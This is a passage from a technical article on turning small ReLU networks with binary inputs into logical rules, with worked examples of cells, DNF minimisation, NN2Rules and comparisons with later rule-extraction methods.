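Such a formula can also be derived without activation patterns. In *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, Pan and Srikumar (2015) prove that any classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU units is an OR of ANDs of threshold functions, with no conditions on individual units. Their result follows from the fact that ReLU(a) is the larger of 0 and a. The units with positive output weights therefore contribute the largest sum one can get by choosing a subset of them and adding their weighted pre-activations. Likewise, the units with negative output weights subtract the largest sum one can get from them. The output is positive exactly when some subset of the positive units keeps the total above 0 whichever subset of the negative units one subtracts.

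In the example network, h1 and h3 have positive output weights and h2 has a negative one. There are four ways to choose from h1 and h3, and each gives two inequalities, one with h2 subtracted and one without. Choosing neither h1 nor h3 leaves −0.25, which is never positive. Choosing h3 alone covers only the input 1001, which the other choices also cover. Two choices remain:

(x1 + x2 − 0.75 > 0 ∧ x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 2x4 + 2.25 > 0) ∨ (3x1 + x2 + 2x4 − 3.75 > 0 ∧ 3x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 0.75 > 0)

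The four expressions are the affine maps of cells 100, 110, 101 and 111. The formula is shorter than F, but its two halves overlap. The inputs 1001, 1100 and 1101 satisfy both, so the counts for the halves don't add up to the number of class-1 inputs, and knowing which half is true doesn't reveal which units are active.

With p positive and r negative units, this construction uses 2^(p+r) threshold functions. Pan and Srikumar show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable for real-valued inputs. Some networks with n ReLU units, all with output weights of the same sign, have no equivalent network with a single hidden layer of fewer than 2^n − 1 threshold units. For binary inputs, they cite a result by Martens and colleagues that a quadratic number of threshold units is enough. But such a threshold network might not be an OR of ANDs, so it may be no easier to read than the original.

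### Pure and mixed cells

A cell is pure if all its binary inputs have the same class, and mixed otherwise. In a pure cell, the activation pattern alone determines the class, so the rule needs the threshold condition on the affine map only for mixed cells. Pure class-0 cells contribute nothing to F.

| Cell | Class-1 inputs | Type | Rule for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 of 3 | pure | none |
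| 010 | 0 of 1 | pure | none |
| 100 | 4 of 4 | pure | unit conditions only |
| 101 | 1 of 1 | pure | unit conditions only |
| 110 | 1 of 4 | mixed | unit conditions and x1 |
| 111 | 2 of 3 | mixed | unit conditions and not both x2 and x3 |

The last two rows use simpler conditions than the affine maps because the unit conditions fix some of the attributes. In cell 111, h3 is active, so x1 and x4 are both 1. The map 3x1 − x2 − 2x3 − 0.75 then becomes 2.25 − x2 − 2x3, which is negative only if x2 and x3 are both 1. In cell 110, every binary input has x2 = 1. If x1 is 0, the map becomes 1.25 − 2x3 − 2x4. This is negative because h2 is active, which requires at least one of x3 and x4 to be 1. If x1 is 1, the unit conditions force x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, and the output is 0.25.

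Linear programming can often show that a cell is pure without listing its inputs. If the smallest value of the map over the cell is positive, every input there belongs to class 1, and if the largest value is at most 0, every input belongs to class 0. Tightening the unit conditions first helps. In cell 100, the condition x1 + x2 > 0.5 allows the point (0.6, 0, 0, 0), where the map x1 + x2 − 0.75 is negative. But for bits the condition means x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so the map is at least 0.25. The same tightening is enough for the other three pure cells. If the test fails, the cell may still be pure, and one has to count its class-1 inputs or search for an input of each class.

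### Minimising the example

The cells contain eight class-1 inputs: 0100, 1000, 1010 and 1100 in cell 100, 1001 in cell 101, 1110 in cell 110, and 1011 and 1101 in cell 111. Writing each as a minterm gives a DNF with eight terms and 32 literals.

The standard exact way to shorten a DNF is the Quine–McCluskey method, also called the tabular method. Willard Quine introduced it in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it in *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (1956). It finds all prime implicants by merging terms, then selects enough of them to cover every class-1 input.

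Two terms merge if they differ in a single attribute, which then drops out. For example, 1000 and 1001 merge into 100-, where the dash means that x4 can be either 0 or 1. To avoid comparing every pair, the method groups the terms by their number of 1s and compares only neighbouring groups:

- One 1: 0100, 1000
- Two 1s: 1001, 1010, 1100
- Three 1s: 1011, 1101, 1110

The first round produces ten merged terms: -100, 100-, 10-0, 1-00, 10-1, 1-01, 101-, 1-10, 110- and 11-0. In the second round, two terms merge only if their dashes are in the same places and they differ in one other position. 100- and 101- merge into 10--, and other pairs give 1-0- and 1--0. The term -100 has no partner. No further merges are possible, so the four remaining terms are the prime implicants.

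| Prime implicant | Inputs it covers | Input covered by no other |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ∧ ¬x2 | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 1011 |
| x1 ∧ ¬x3 | 1000, 1001, 1100, 1101 | 1101 |
| x1 ∧ ¬x4 | 1000, 1010, 1100, 1110 | 1110 |
| x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4 | 0100, 1100 | 0100 |

The last column shows that every term is needed, since dropping any one of them would leave an input uncovered. The smallest DNF is therefore

(x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x4) ∨ (x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4),

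with nine literals instead of 32. In words, the network assigns class 1 if x1 is on and at least one other attribute is off, or if x2 is on while x3 and x4 are off.

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) describes each conjunction in a DNF as a readable rule that gives a sufficient condition for the positive class. None of these rules corresponds to a single cell. For example, x1 ∧ ¬x2 covers inputs from cells 100, 101 and 111.

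Explaining class-0 decisions requires the prime implicants of class 0. Here the same procedure gives (¬x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x3) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x4) ∨ (x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4). The network assigns 1111 to class 0 because x2, x3 and x4 all equal 1.

### Why minimal formulas can be long

Other networks have no short DNF. One example has ten binary inputs and a single hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 4.5), and assigns class 1 when the unit's output exceeds 0.25, which happens when at least five inputs are on. The network has two cells, both pure, and one inequality describes it completely. Its smallest DNF has C(10, 5) = 252 terms, one for each set of five inputs. Every term is needed, because an input vector with exactly five 1s satisfies only the term for those five inputs. With 20 inputs and a threshold of ten, the smallest DNF has 184,756 terms.

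A list of cells can therefore be much shorter than a DNF. It can also be easier to understand if the inequalities are simple, such as "at least five of ten", but a sum with ten different decimal weights is hard to interpret.

### Why they may not be unique

The smallest DNF can also fail to be unique. Consider a network with three inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5) and ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5), whose output is the first minus five times the second minus 0.25. It assigns class 1 unless all three inputs are equal. Each of the six class-1 inputs satisfies two of the six prime implicants, so no prime implicant is indispensable. There are two smallest formulas, each with three terms:

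- (¬x1 ∧ x3) ∨ (x2 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2)
- (¬x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3)

They describe the same classifier but have no term in common. An auditor who receives only the first might conclude that the network never uses the rule ¬x1 ∧ x2, although that rule is just as valid. Every Boolean function has exactly one full list of prime implicants, so giving that list avoids the arbitrary choice, but it is usually longer.

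When the indispensable prime implicants don't cover every class-1 input, the second stage of Quine–McCluskey has to find the fewest prime implicants that together do, which is a set-cover problem. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a short proof that deciding whether a DNF with k terms exists is NP-complete, even given the whole truth table. They credit the result to Masek, who proved it in the 1970s but never published the proof.

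The proof turns a restricted set-cover problem into a truth table. Each element gets a bit string, and each set gets a string with a 1 wherever any of its elements has a 1. The strings are short enough to keep the table small, but long enough that an element's 1s all lie among a set's 1s only if the set contains that element. The function is 1 on the elements' strings, "don't care" on other strings whose 1s lie among those of some set, and 0 elsewhere. One term can then cover only elements that belong to a common set, so the minimum number of terms equals the minimum number of sets needed to cover all the elements. A final step adds two variables to remove the "don't care" entries.

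A common substitute for exact selection is a greedy method that repeatedly adds the prime implicant covering the most uncovered inputs. Allender and colleagues note that the result has at most O(log N) times as many terms as the smallest DNF, where N is the number of rows in the truth table. Since N = 2^n, this bound grows in proportion to the number of attributes, n. They also construct functions for which the greedy result exceeds the smallest DNF by a factor of this order.

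### Espresso

Finding all the prime implicants can be a problem before selection even starts. Each attribute can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^n possible conjunctions, about 43 million for 16 attributes. Espresso, which Robert Brayton and colleagues developed in the early 1980s for designing computer chips, avoids building the full list. It starts with any DNF for the function and repeats three steps:

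1. Expand each term by removing literals until it is a prime implicant.
2. Remove terms that the others make redundant.
3. Shrink each term as far as possible while the formula still covers every class-1 input, so that the next expansion can go in a different direction.

It stops when the formula no longer gets smaller. For the network that tests whether three inputs are equal, the first two steps might produce

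(¬x1 ∧ x3) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x3) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2).

The formula has one more term than it needs, even though no single term can be removed as it stands. The third step can shrink ¬x1 ∧ x2 to the single input 010, because ¬x1 ∧ x3 already covers 011. Expanding 010 in the other direction gives x2 ∧ ¬x3, which also covers 110. The term x1 ∧ ¬x3 is then redundant, and removing it leaves the first of the two smallest formulas.

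Espresso usually finds a DNF close to the smallest one, but doesn't guarantee the minimum. The result is exact either way, since every step preserves the function. A non-minimal rule is just somewhat harder to read.

### Ranking rules by coverage and purity

A reader faced with many rules needs to know which ones matter most. For a cell, coverage is its share of the binary inputs, and purity is the fraction of its inputs that belong to its majority class. Sorting the example's cells by purity and then by coverage gives this order:

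| Cell | Majority class | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 000 | 0 | 18.75% | 100% |
| 101 | 1 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 010 | 0 | 6.25% | 100% |
| 110 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 111 | 1 | 18.75% | 67% |

The four pure cells classify nine of the 16 inputs without error. Assigning the majority class to the other two cells misclassifies 1110 and 1111, which gives a fidelity of 87.5%, the highest possible for rules based only on activation patterns. Adding the threshold condition for either mixed cell corrects one of the two errors.

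The terms of a DNF are 100% pure, because an implicant guarantees its class, so they differ only in coverage. The first three terms of the example's formula each cover 25% of the inputs, and the fourth covers 12.5%. The terms overlap, so these figures add up to 87.5% even though only half the inputs belong to class 1. A ranked list should therefore count, for each term, only the inputs that earlier terms don't cover. In the order given above, the terms add four, two, one and one inputs. The first two terms alone agree with the network on 14 of the 16 inputs and miss 1110 and 0100.

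If records from the network's actual use are available, their frequencies may give a more useful ranking.

### Two explanations of one decision

The network assigns 1110 to class 1. One explanation uses the input's cell, 110, where h1 contributes 1.5, h2 subtracts 1 and the output bias subtracts 0.25, leaving y = 0.25. This shows how the network computed y and that the decision was close.

The prime implicant x1 ∧ ¬x4 explains the same decision because, with x1 on and x4 off, the class is 1 whatever x2 and x3 are. The outputs for 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110 are 0.25, 0.25, 1.25 and 0.25. The first three inputs lie in cell 100 and the last in cell 110, so the rule also holds outside the cell that produced the decision.

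The weights of a cell's map can give a wrong prediction when changing an attribute moves the input into another cell. In cell 110, the weight on x2 is −1, so switching x2 off would raise y from 0.25 to 1.25 if the input stayed in that cell. But the new input, 1010, lies in cell 100, and y stays at 0.25. Switching x2 off lowers h1 by 1, which subtracts 1 from the output, and lowers h2 from 0.5 to 0, which adds 1. Under the map for cell 110, h2 would fall to −0.5, which would add 2.

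The other attributes show the same problem:

| Change to 1110 | New input | Prediction from cell 110 | Actual y | New cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 off | 0110 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 110 |
| x2 off | 1010 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| x3 off | 1100 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 100 |
| x4 on | 1111 | −1.75 | −0.75 | 111 |

Only the first predicted value is correct, because only that change leaves the input in its cell. The predicted classes happen to be right in all four cases, but this is not always so. The map for cell 100 is x1 + x2 − 0.75, which gives x3 no weight, yet switching x3 on changes 0100 from class 1 to class 0 because 0110 lies in cell 110. In cell 000 every weight is 0, but switching on x1 alone changes 0000 to class 1.

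Such crossings are common with binary inputs. In the example, 32 pairs of inputs differ in one attribute, and in 22 of them the two inputs lie in different cells. A real-valued input can usually change slightly without leaving its cell, but the smallest possible change to a binary input flips a whole bit. The weights are therefore reliable only for comparing inputs in the same cell, and any other comparison requires running the network or evaluating the formula.

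### Getting the same formula from a truth table

One objection is that cells are unnecessary. Running the example network on its 16 inputs also finds the eight class-1 inputs, and Quine–McCluskey then returns the same four terms. *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features* (Mereani and Howe, 2019) extracts rules in exactly this way, treating the network as a black box.

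Their networks detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. They used 43,218 files, 19,122 for training and 24,096 for testing. Each feature records whether a script contains a certain word or symbol, such as "Alert" or "<". They selected and ranked 34 of 62 such features, then trained two networks with ten hidden units each, one on all 34 and one on the top 16.

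The 16-feature network's truth table has 2^16 = 65,536 rows. The network labels 41,549 of them malicious and 23,987 benign. Minimisation reduced the benign rows to 2,560 rules, and any script that matches none of them counts as malicious. These rules agree with the network on every input, so they share its test accuracy of 99.78%. Mereani and Howe minimised the table with the program Logic Friday, which they describe as using the tabular method. But Logic Friday is a front end to Espresso, so 2,560 may not be the smallest possible number of rules.

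The 16 features include both "&" and "&#", and any script that contains "&#" also contains "&". If the features record whether each string is present, a quarter of the table's rows describe scripts that can't exist. Treating those rows as "don't care" could shorten the rules without changing their output for any real script.

For the 34-feature network, a full truth table would have about 17 billion rows, which Mereani and Howe considered infeasible. They approximated it with a table of the top 16 features. For each row, they filled in the other 18 features from 1,024 training scripts, ran the network on each resulting input, and recorded the majority class. This took more than five days and produced 2,488 rules with a test accuracy of 99.90%, compared with 99.88% for the network. Despite their similar accuracy, the rules and the network disagree on at least three test files, because the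 rules made 24 errors and the network made 27. The rules' fidelity to the network across all 17 billion possible inputs is unknown.

In a follow-up, *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Other Classifiers Applied to XSS Detection*, Mereani and Howe (2021) reduced the extraction time to about three hours by starting with 32 samples per row and taking more only if the vote was close. The accuracy was 99.87%. They also applied the exact method to two 16-feature classifiers that have no hidden units. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a script by the most similar training examples, gave 1,598 rules, and a linear support vector machine gave 8,043. The linear classifier needed by far the most rules of the three models, even though it is the simplest, a single threshold function.

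Mereani and Howe conclude that the rules make every decision auditable, since one can look up the rule behind it. They are less sure that a person can understand an individual decision when there are thousands of rules.

The objection is correct about the final formula. If a full scan is feasible, cells can't make the formula more accurate or shorter, because the smallest DNF depends only on the truth table. Cells are more useful when there are many attributes and few hidden units. If the 34-feature network used ReLU units, its ten units would make at most 1,024 cells. Each cell would have ten unit conditions and one affine condition, and together these would describe the network exactly, without sampling. Converting that description to a DNF could still produce an unmanageable formula.

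Cells also preserve information that a truth table of classes discards. They show how close each decision was, which units contributed to it, and which inputs the network processes with the same linear formula. This information is about the particular network, and another network with the same truth table can have quite different cells. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) converts learned Boolean circuits into ReLU networks that make the same predictions on binary inputs. For the example's formula, one can build such a network with one hidden unit per term:

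y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x1 − x4) + ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4) − 0.5

The new network gives the same class as the example network on all 16 inputs, but it has nine occupied cells instead of six, and all nine are pure. One cell contains the eight class-0 inputs, and each class-1 input has its own cell. The prime implicant x1 ∧ ¬x4 explains the decision on 1110 equally well in both networks, but the explanation by cell changes completely. In the new network, 1110 activates only the third unit, and its output is 0.5.

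## Building a rule list unit by unit

The conditions that define a cell are inequalities on weighted sums, which the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) calls oblique rules. Most readers would prefer conditions on attribute values, such as "the colour is red". NN2Rules (Lal and Mithal, 2022) works with attribute values from the start. It needs one-hot coded attributes but no special training, and it returns a list of class-1 rules that agrees with the network on every admissible input.

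### Pairs of rules and linear functions

NN2Rules stores each unit as a list of pairs. Each pair contains a rule, which is a conjunction of attribute values, and the linear function that the unit computes on every input satisfying the rule. Lal and Mithal call this function the unit's behaviour. The behaviour is 0 where the unit is off. Older decompositional methods recorded only a constant, 0 or 1, for each rule.

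Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big, so there are five binary inputs and six possible tomatoes. The two hidden units are

- n1 = ReLU(4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)
- n2 = ReLU(3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

and the tomato counts as ripe if n1 + n2 − 1 is positive. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so yellow = 1 − red and small = 1 − medium − big. Substituting these gives

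- n1 = ReLU(3 red + medium + big − 3)
- n2 = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

If the tomato is red, both units output medium + big. If it is yellow, neither pre-activation can exceed 0, so both units output 0. Each unit therefore needs only two pairs, (red, medium + big) and (yellow, 0).

### LINRULE

LINRULE produces the list for a first-layer unit. It groups the weights by attribute, subtracts the smallest weight in each group from every weight in that group, and adds the subtracted amounts to the bias. This doesn't change the unit's output on admissible inputs, because each attribute has exactly one value. For n1, the colour weights 4 and 1 become 3 and 0, the size weights 1, 2 and 2 become 0, 1 and 1, and the bias rises from −5 to −3.

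No weight is now negative, so the sum of the weights for the values chosen so far is a lower bound on the total. In n1, red alone contributes 3, which is enough to offset the bias, so a rule that includes "red" needs no condition on size.

A recursive search called SELECTWEIGHTS finds all such rules, taking the attributes in a fixed order. At each step it compares the remaining weights with the amount still needed:

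1. If even the largest remaining weights can't exceed that amount, it abandons the branch.
2. If the smallest remaining weights already reach it, the values chosen so far become a rule.
3. Otherwise it tries each value of the next attribute, heaviest first.

The search also saves work by reusing rules. If a combination of values switches the unit on, replacing a lighter value with a heavier one keeps it on. Every rule that begins with a lighter value therefore matches or extends a rule that begins with the next heavier one, apart from the first value. The algorithm copies the rules for the heavier value, swaps the first value, and adds conditions where the total is now too low to switch the unit on.

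A second search with all the weights negated finds the combinations that switch the unit off. Together the two searches should cover every input, but the published pseudocode can miss ties, where the pre-activation is exactly 0. Suppose a unit depends on one attribute whose three values have weights 2, 1 and 0, and its bias is −1. The middle value gives a pre-activation of 0, and both searches discard it at step 1. Its inputs then have no rule, and the final list would assign them to class 0 whatever the network outputs. Requiring a positive pre-activation for "on" and accepting 0 as "off" would fix this. Ties are rare with trained decimal weights, so this probably had no effect on the published results.

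### NEURONRULE

For every later unit, including the output, NEURONRULE takes one pair from the list of each unit in the previous layer and conjoins their rules. If the rules contradict each other, as "red" and "yellow" do, it discards the combination. Otherwise it multiplies the behaviours by the later unit's weights and adds the products and the bias. The sum is a linear function of the original attributes, so LINRULE can split the inputs that satisfy the conjoined rule into those that switch the later unit on and those that switch it off.

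In the tomato network, the output's pre-activation is 2(medium + big) − 1 if the tomato is red and −1 if it is yellow. LINRULE then finds two rules for ripe tomatoes, "red and medium" and "red and big". The output unit uses a sigmoid, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when its pre-activation is positive, so the algorithm can treat it like a ReLU unit.

Each rule in the final list fixes the state of every hidden unit, so, ties aside, it lies inside one cell. A cell may need many such rules. In the example network, for instance, the list can't contain x1 ∧ ¬x2, because that rule covers inputs from three cells.

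### The fixed attribute order

A unit in a later layer with p inputs, each with a list of n rules, has up to n^p combinations of rules to conjoin. Lal and Mithal avoid checking them all by requiring every rule to list attributes in the same order without skipping any, so a rule can include size only if it also includes colour. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one is a prefix of the longer one, and their conjunction is the longer rule. For example, "red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", while "yellow" and "red, small" contradict each other.

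If both lists are in alphabetical order, a single pass through them finds all the compatible pairs. Two lists of n rules produce at most 2n conjunctions. Combining p lists two at a time takes O(pn log(pn)) steps, including the sorting. But n can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so the whole algorithm isn't fast in general.

The cost of the fixed order is that one rule may break into several, which Lal and Mithal call fragmentation. It is easy to see in the example network, with the attributes in the order x1, x2, x3, x4:

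| Unit | Rules if irrelevant attributes could be skipped | Rules in the fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 6 | 12 |
| h3 | 3 | 9 |

The unit h2 doesn't depend on x1, but each of its rules must begin with a value for x1, so every rule appears twice. For h3, each rule that includes x4 needs four copies, one for each setting of x2 and x3.

The three lists allow 3 × 12 × 9 = 324 combinations, of which 14 are consistent. Applying LINRULE to the output then gives eight class-1 rules, each of which includes all four attributes. These rules are the eight minterms of the truth table, whereas the smallest DNF has four terms. The order x1, x4, x2, x3 gives seven rules, because one rule then covers both 1000 and 1010.

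The order causes only part of the excess. The published algorithm also has no step for merging rules, so the inputs 1000 and 1001 have separate rules because they lie in different cells, although both belong to class 1. Repeatedly merging rules that differ only in their last attribute would reduce the eight rules to four: 10--, 110-, 1110 and 0100. These have 13 literals, compared with nine in the smallest DNF.

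Sometimes the fixed order adds no rules. For the function "at least five of ten inputs are on", the ordered list has 252 rules, the same number as the smallest DNF. Lal and Mithal leave how to choose a good order, and how to avoid needing a fixed one, to future research.

### How long the exact lists were

Lal and Mithal tested the algorithm on four data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning benchmarks. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether an Indonesian woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable. They sorted the values of each numerical attribute into three bins. Each network had two hidden layers, of six and three units.

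The full lists had a fidelity of 1 on all four data sets, as the construction guarantees. The table counts only class-1 rules, since any input that matches none of them belongs to class 0. A rule has training support if at least one training example satisfies it.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Distinct class-1 training cases | Rules in full list | Rules with training support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
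| Adult Income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

Lal and Mithal emphasise that the full lists are much shorter than the number of possible inputs, but the lists are still too long for people to read in full. On Adult Income the list is about seven times as long as a list of the class-1 training cases, and on Contraception it is six times as long. A list of training cases can't replace the rules, because it doesn't show what the network does with new inputs.

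Most of the 12,802 rules must come from translating each cell's inequalities into attribute values. Nine hidden units have at most 2^9 = 512 activation patterns, so a list with one set of inequalities per cell would have at most 512 entries.

A full scan would also have been easy on these data sets, since a network with nine hidden units can process 108,864 inputs almost instantly. Minimising the resulting truth table would give an exact list at most as long as the one from NN2Rules, and perhaps far shorter. Lal and Mithal don't report this comparison, so the experiment shows that their method works but not that it is the best choice at this size. They have published their code, with Contraception as the demonstration, so the comparison would be simple to run.

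### Pruning by training support

To get shorter lists, Lal and Mithal kept only the rules with training support. They compared these with a decision tree trained on the true labels and with a simple version of TREPAN, which learned from the network's answers on the training examples without the original's additional queries. They measured fidelity on all test examples and then on the ones that the network misclassified:

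| Data set | Test examples | Decision tree | TREPAN | Supported rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | all | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| Adult Income | network's errors | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.982 |
| Contraception | all | 0.820 | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| Contraception | network's errors | 0.798 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| Nursery | all | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Nursery | network's errors | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.531 |
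| Cars | all | 0.931 | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| Cars | network's errors | 0.462 | 0.385 | 0.538 |

Pruning works very well on Adult Income, where about 4% of the rules reproduce 99.2% of the network's test predictions, because most of the other rules describe combinations of attributes that are rare or absent in the data. It works poorly on Nursery and Cars, where it removes only 14% and 10% of the rules, yet the remaining rules agree with the network on barely half of its errors.

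The likely reason is that these two data sets contain every possible input exactly once. A rule without training support can then cover only test examples, so dropping it always lowers fidelity on the test set. The published figures are consistent with a test set of one fifth of the data in which each dropped rule covers one example. On Nursery, the pruned list would then disagree with the network on 38 of 2,592 test examples, including 15 of the 32 that the network misclassifies. On Cars, it would disagree on 19 of 346, including six of the network's 13 errors. These counts also reproduce the pruned lists' published accuracies, 0.985 and 0.942.

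If this reconstruction is right, the comparison on Cars means little, because the pruned rules agree with the network on seven of its 13 errors, the decision tree on six and TREPAN on five. The difference is larger on Nursery, where the pruned rules agree with the network on 17 of its 32 errors and TREPAN on 28. Pruning there changed the answer on 47% of the network's errors but on fewer than 1% of the examples that the network classified correctly.

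Pruning can only change predictions from class 1 to class 0, because an input that loses its rule falls to class 0. The pruned list therefore corrects some of the network's false positives, and on Contraception it was slightly more accurate than the network (0.654 compared with 0.647). These corrections may be welcome if the rules are to replace the network, but they hide some of the network's mistakes from an auditor looking for them.

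Lal and Mithal relate the result to how quickly fidelity rises as one adds rules in order of support. It rises fastest on Adult Income, where a few rules cover most people, and slowest on Cars. Training support is thus a reasonable guide to which rules matter for typical inputs, but a poor guide to where the network makes mistakes.

### Later rule extractors

Later rule extractors have mostly given up exactness for shorter lists. Many use ECLAIRE as a baseline. This method, from *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), learns classifiers from the hidden layers and combines them into one rule set. It runs in polynomial time but can return hundreds of rules.

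*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaces ECLAIRE's decision trees with an optimisation method that penalises both the number of rules and their length. It starts with rules learned from the network's predictions, then uses the hidden layers to look for rules that would correct the remaining disagreements, keeping a new rule only if it improves fidelity. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) selects the hidden units that best separate the classes, finds a threshold for each, and learns rules based on which units exceed their thresholds.

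The following table gives the average fidelity and number of rules over five random splits of the data. XOR is an artificial task, MAGIC contains telescope measurements, and the MB data sets describe breast tumours.

| Data set | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%, 87 rules | 92.4%, 3.6 rules | 90.3%, 10.8 rules |
| MAGIC | 87.4%, 392 rules | 91.5%, 7.4 rules | 90.8%, 6.0 rules |
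| MB-ER | 94.7%, 48 rules | 94.7%, 5.9 rules | 92.7%, 5.8 rules |
| MB-HIST | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.6%, 6.8 rules | 92.0%, 3.6 rules |

Six rules are few enough for a person to read, but on these data sets they disagree with the network on 5% to 10% of test examples. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for NN2Rules, because the inputs are mostly numerical and not all the networks used ReLU units. Neither comparison reports fidelity separately for the examples the network misclassifies, so it is unknown whether these methods have the same weakness as pruning by support.

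*Bern2Edge* (2026) also uses the Adult data, but with networks built from Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLU units. Its compact rule sets cover 77.6% to 89.5% of test examples. Lowering a setting called the same-coverage penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 raises coverage to 89.9% to 95.8%, but it also produces more rules and slightly lowers accuracy on the examples covered.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep conditions on hidden units as intermediate steps instead of rewriting every rule in terms of the inputs, so the size of their logic program grows in proportion to the network. The program is not exact, because a decision-tree algorithm learns each step from the training data. In their best result on the XOR task, the program was 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network, and on a harder version it was 83.4% accurate, compared with 91.9%. They define fidelity by comparing these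 accuracies, which is weaker than agreement on individual inputs, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also uses training data to choose which cells to include. It converts a ReLU network into a tree whose tests use weighted sums, and builds only the branches for activation patterns that occur in the training set. This is less drastic than dropping rules without support, because one training example keeps its whole cell, including inputs that never occurred in training. An input with a new pattern has no branch, but the method can add one later.

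None of the papers on these later methods reports both a fidelity of 1 on all admissible inputs and a rule count for an ordinary ReLU network, so NN2Rules remains the clearest measurement of how many rules exactness requires. Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the network. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues train networks designed so that exact rules can be read from them. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) also builds networks that correspond to logical formulas, and argues that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That is true of the approximate methods it discusses, but NN2Rules has no such gap when the attributes are categorical.

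## Reading each cell's linear map as weighted logic

Another way to make a network readable is to change only its inputs. *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (Schmitt, 2024) gives a small ReLU network one input for every minterm instead of one for every attribute. Each cell's linear map then has one weight per minterm, and Schmitt rewrites these weights as a weighted sum of logical expressions. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) adds a way to find expressions that several cells share. The method accepts attributes with any value between 0 and 1, but its expressions only approximate the network.

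### Minterms as inputs

The first step scales every attribute to a number between 0 and 1, which Schmitt interprets as the degree to which an object has some property. Each minterm then gets a value, the product of its literals, where ¬a counts as 1 − a. With two attributes there are four minterms. For an object with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, their values are:

- ¬a ∧ ¬b: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- ¬a ∧ b: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
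- a ∧ ¬b: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- a ∧ b: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The values add up to 1, as the 2^n minterm values of n attributes always do, because they are the probabilities of all the possible outcomes of n independent events. We assume independence only for this calculation, and the attributes of real objects may well be correlated.

The value of any other expression is the sum of the values of the minterms that make it true. For this object, a ∨ b has the value 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.82. Computing values from minterms preserves the laws of Boolean algebra. For example, a ∧ a has the same minterms as a, so its value is 0.8, whereas multiplying 0.8 by itself would give 0.64. If every attribute is 0 or 1, the values are those of ordinary logic.

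### One weight per minterm

Schmitt's networks have 2^n inputs, one layer of ReLU units and one output. Any other layers must be linear. The class is 1 if the output exceeds a threshold τ.

Let w_j[k] be the weight of minterm k in hidden unit j, and v_j the unit's output weight. In a given cell, the output's weight for minterm k is the sum of v_j × w_j[k] over the active units. The weights of cell 101 are therefore those of cell 100 plus those of cell 001. With five units and four attributes, the 32 possible cells have 512 weights in total, but we only need to store 5 × 16 = 80 numbers to compute them.

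Biases need no separate treatment. The minterm values add up to 1, so adding a unit's bias to each of its 2^n weights has the same effect as a separate bias term. An output bias can go into τ.

The cells are still convex in the space of minterm values but may not be convex in the space of the original attributes. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for the four minterms of a and b, in the order above. Its pre-activation is 2(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5), which is positive when both attributes are above 0.5 or both are below. The unit is active in two opposite quarters of the square, so its cell has two separate parts.

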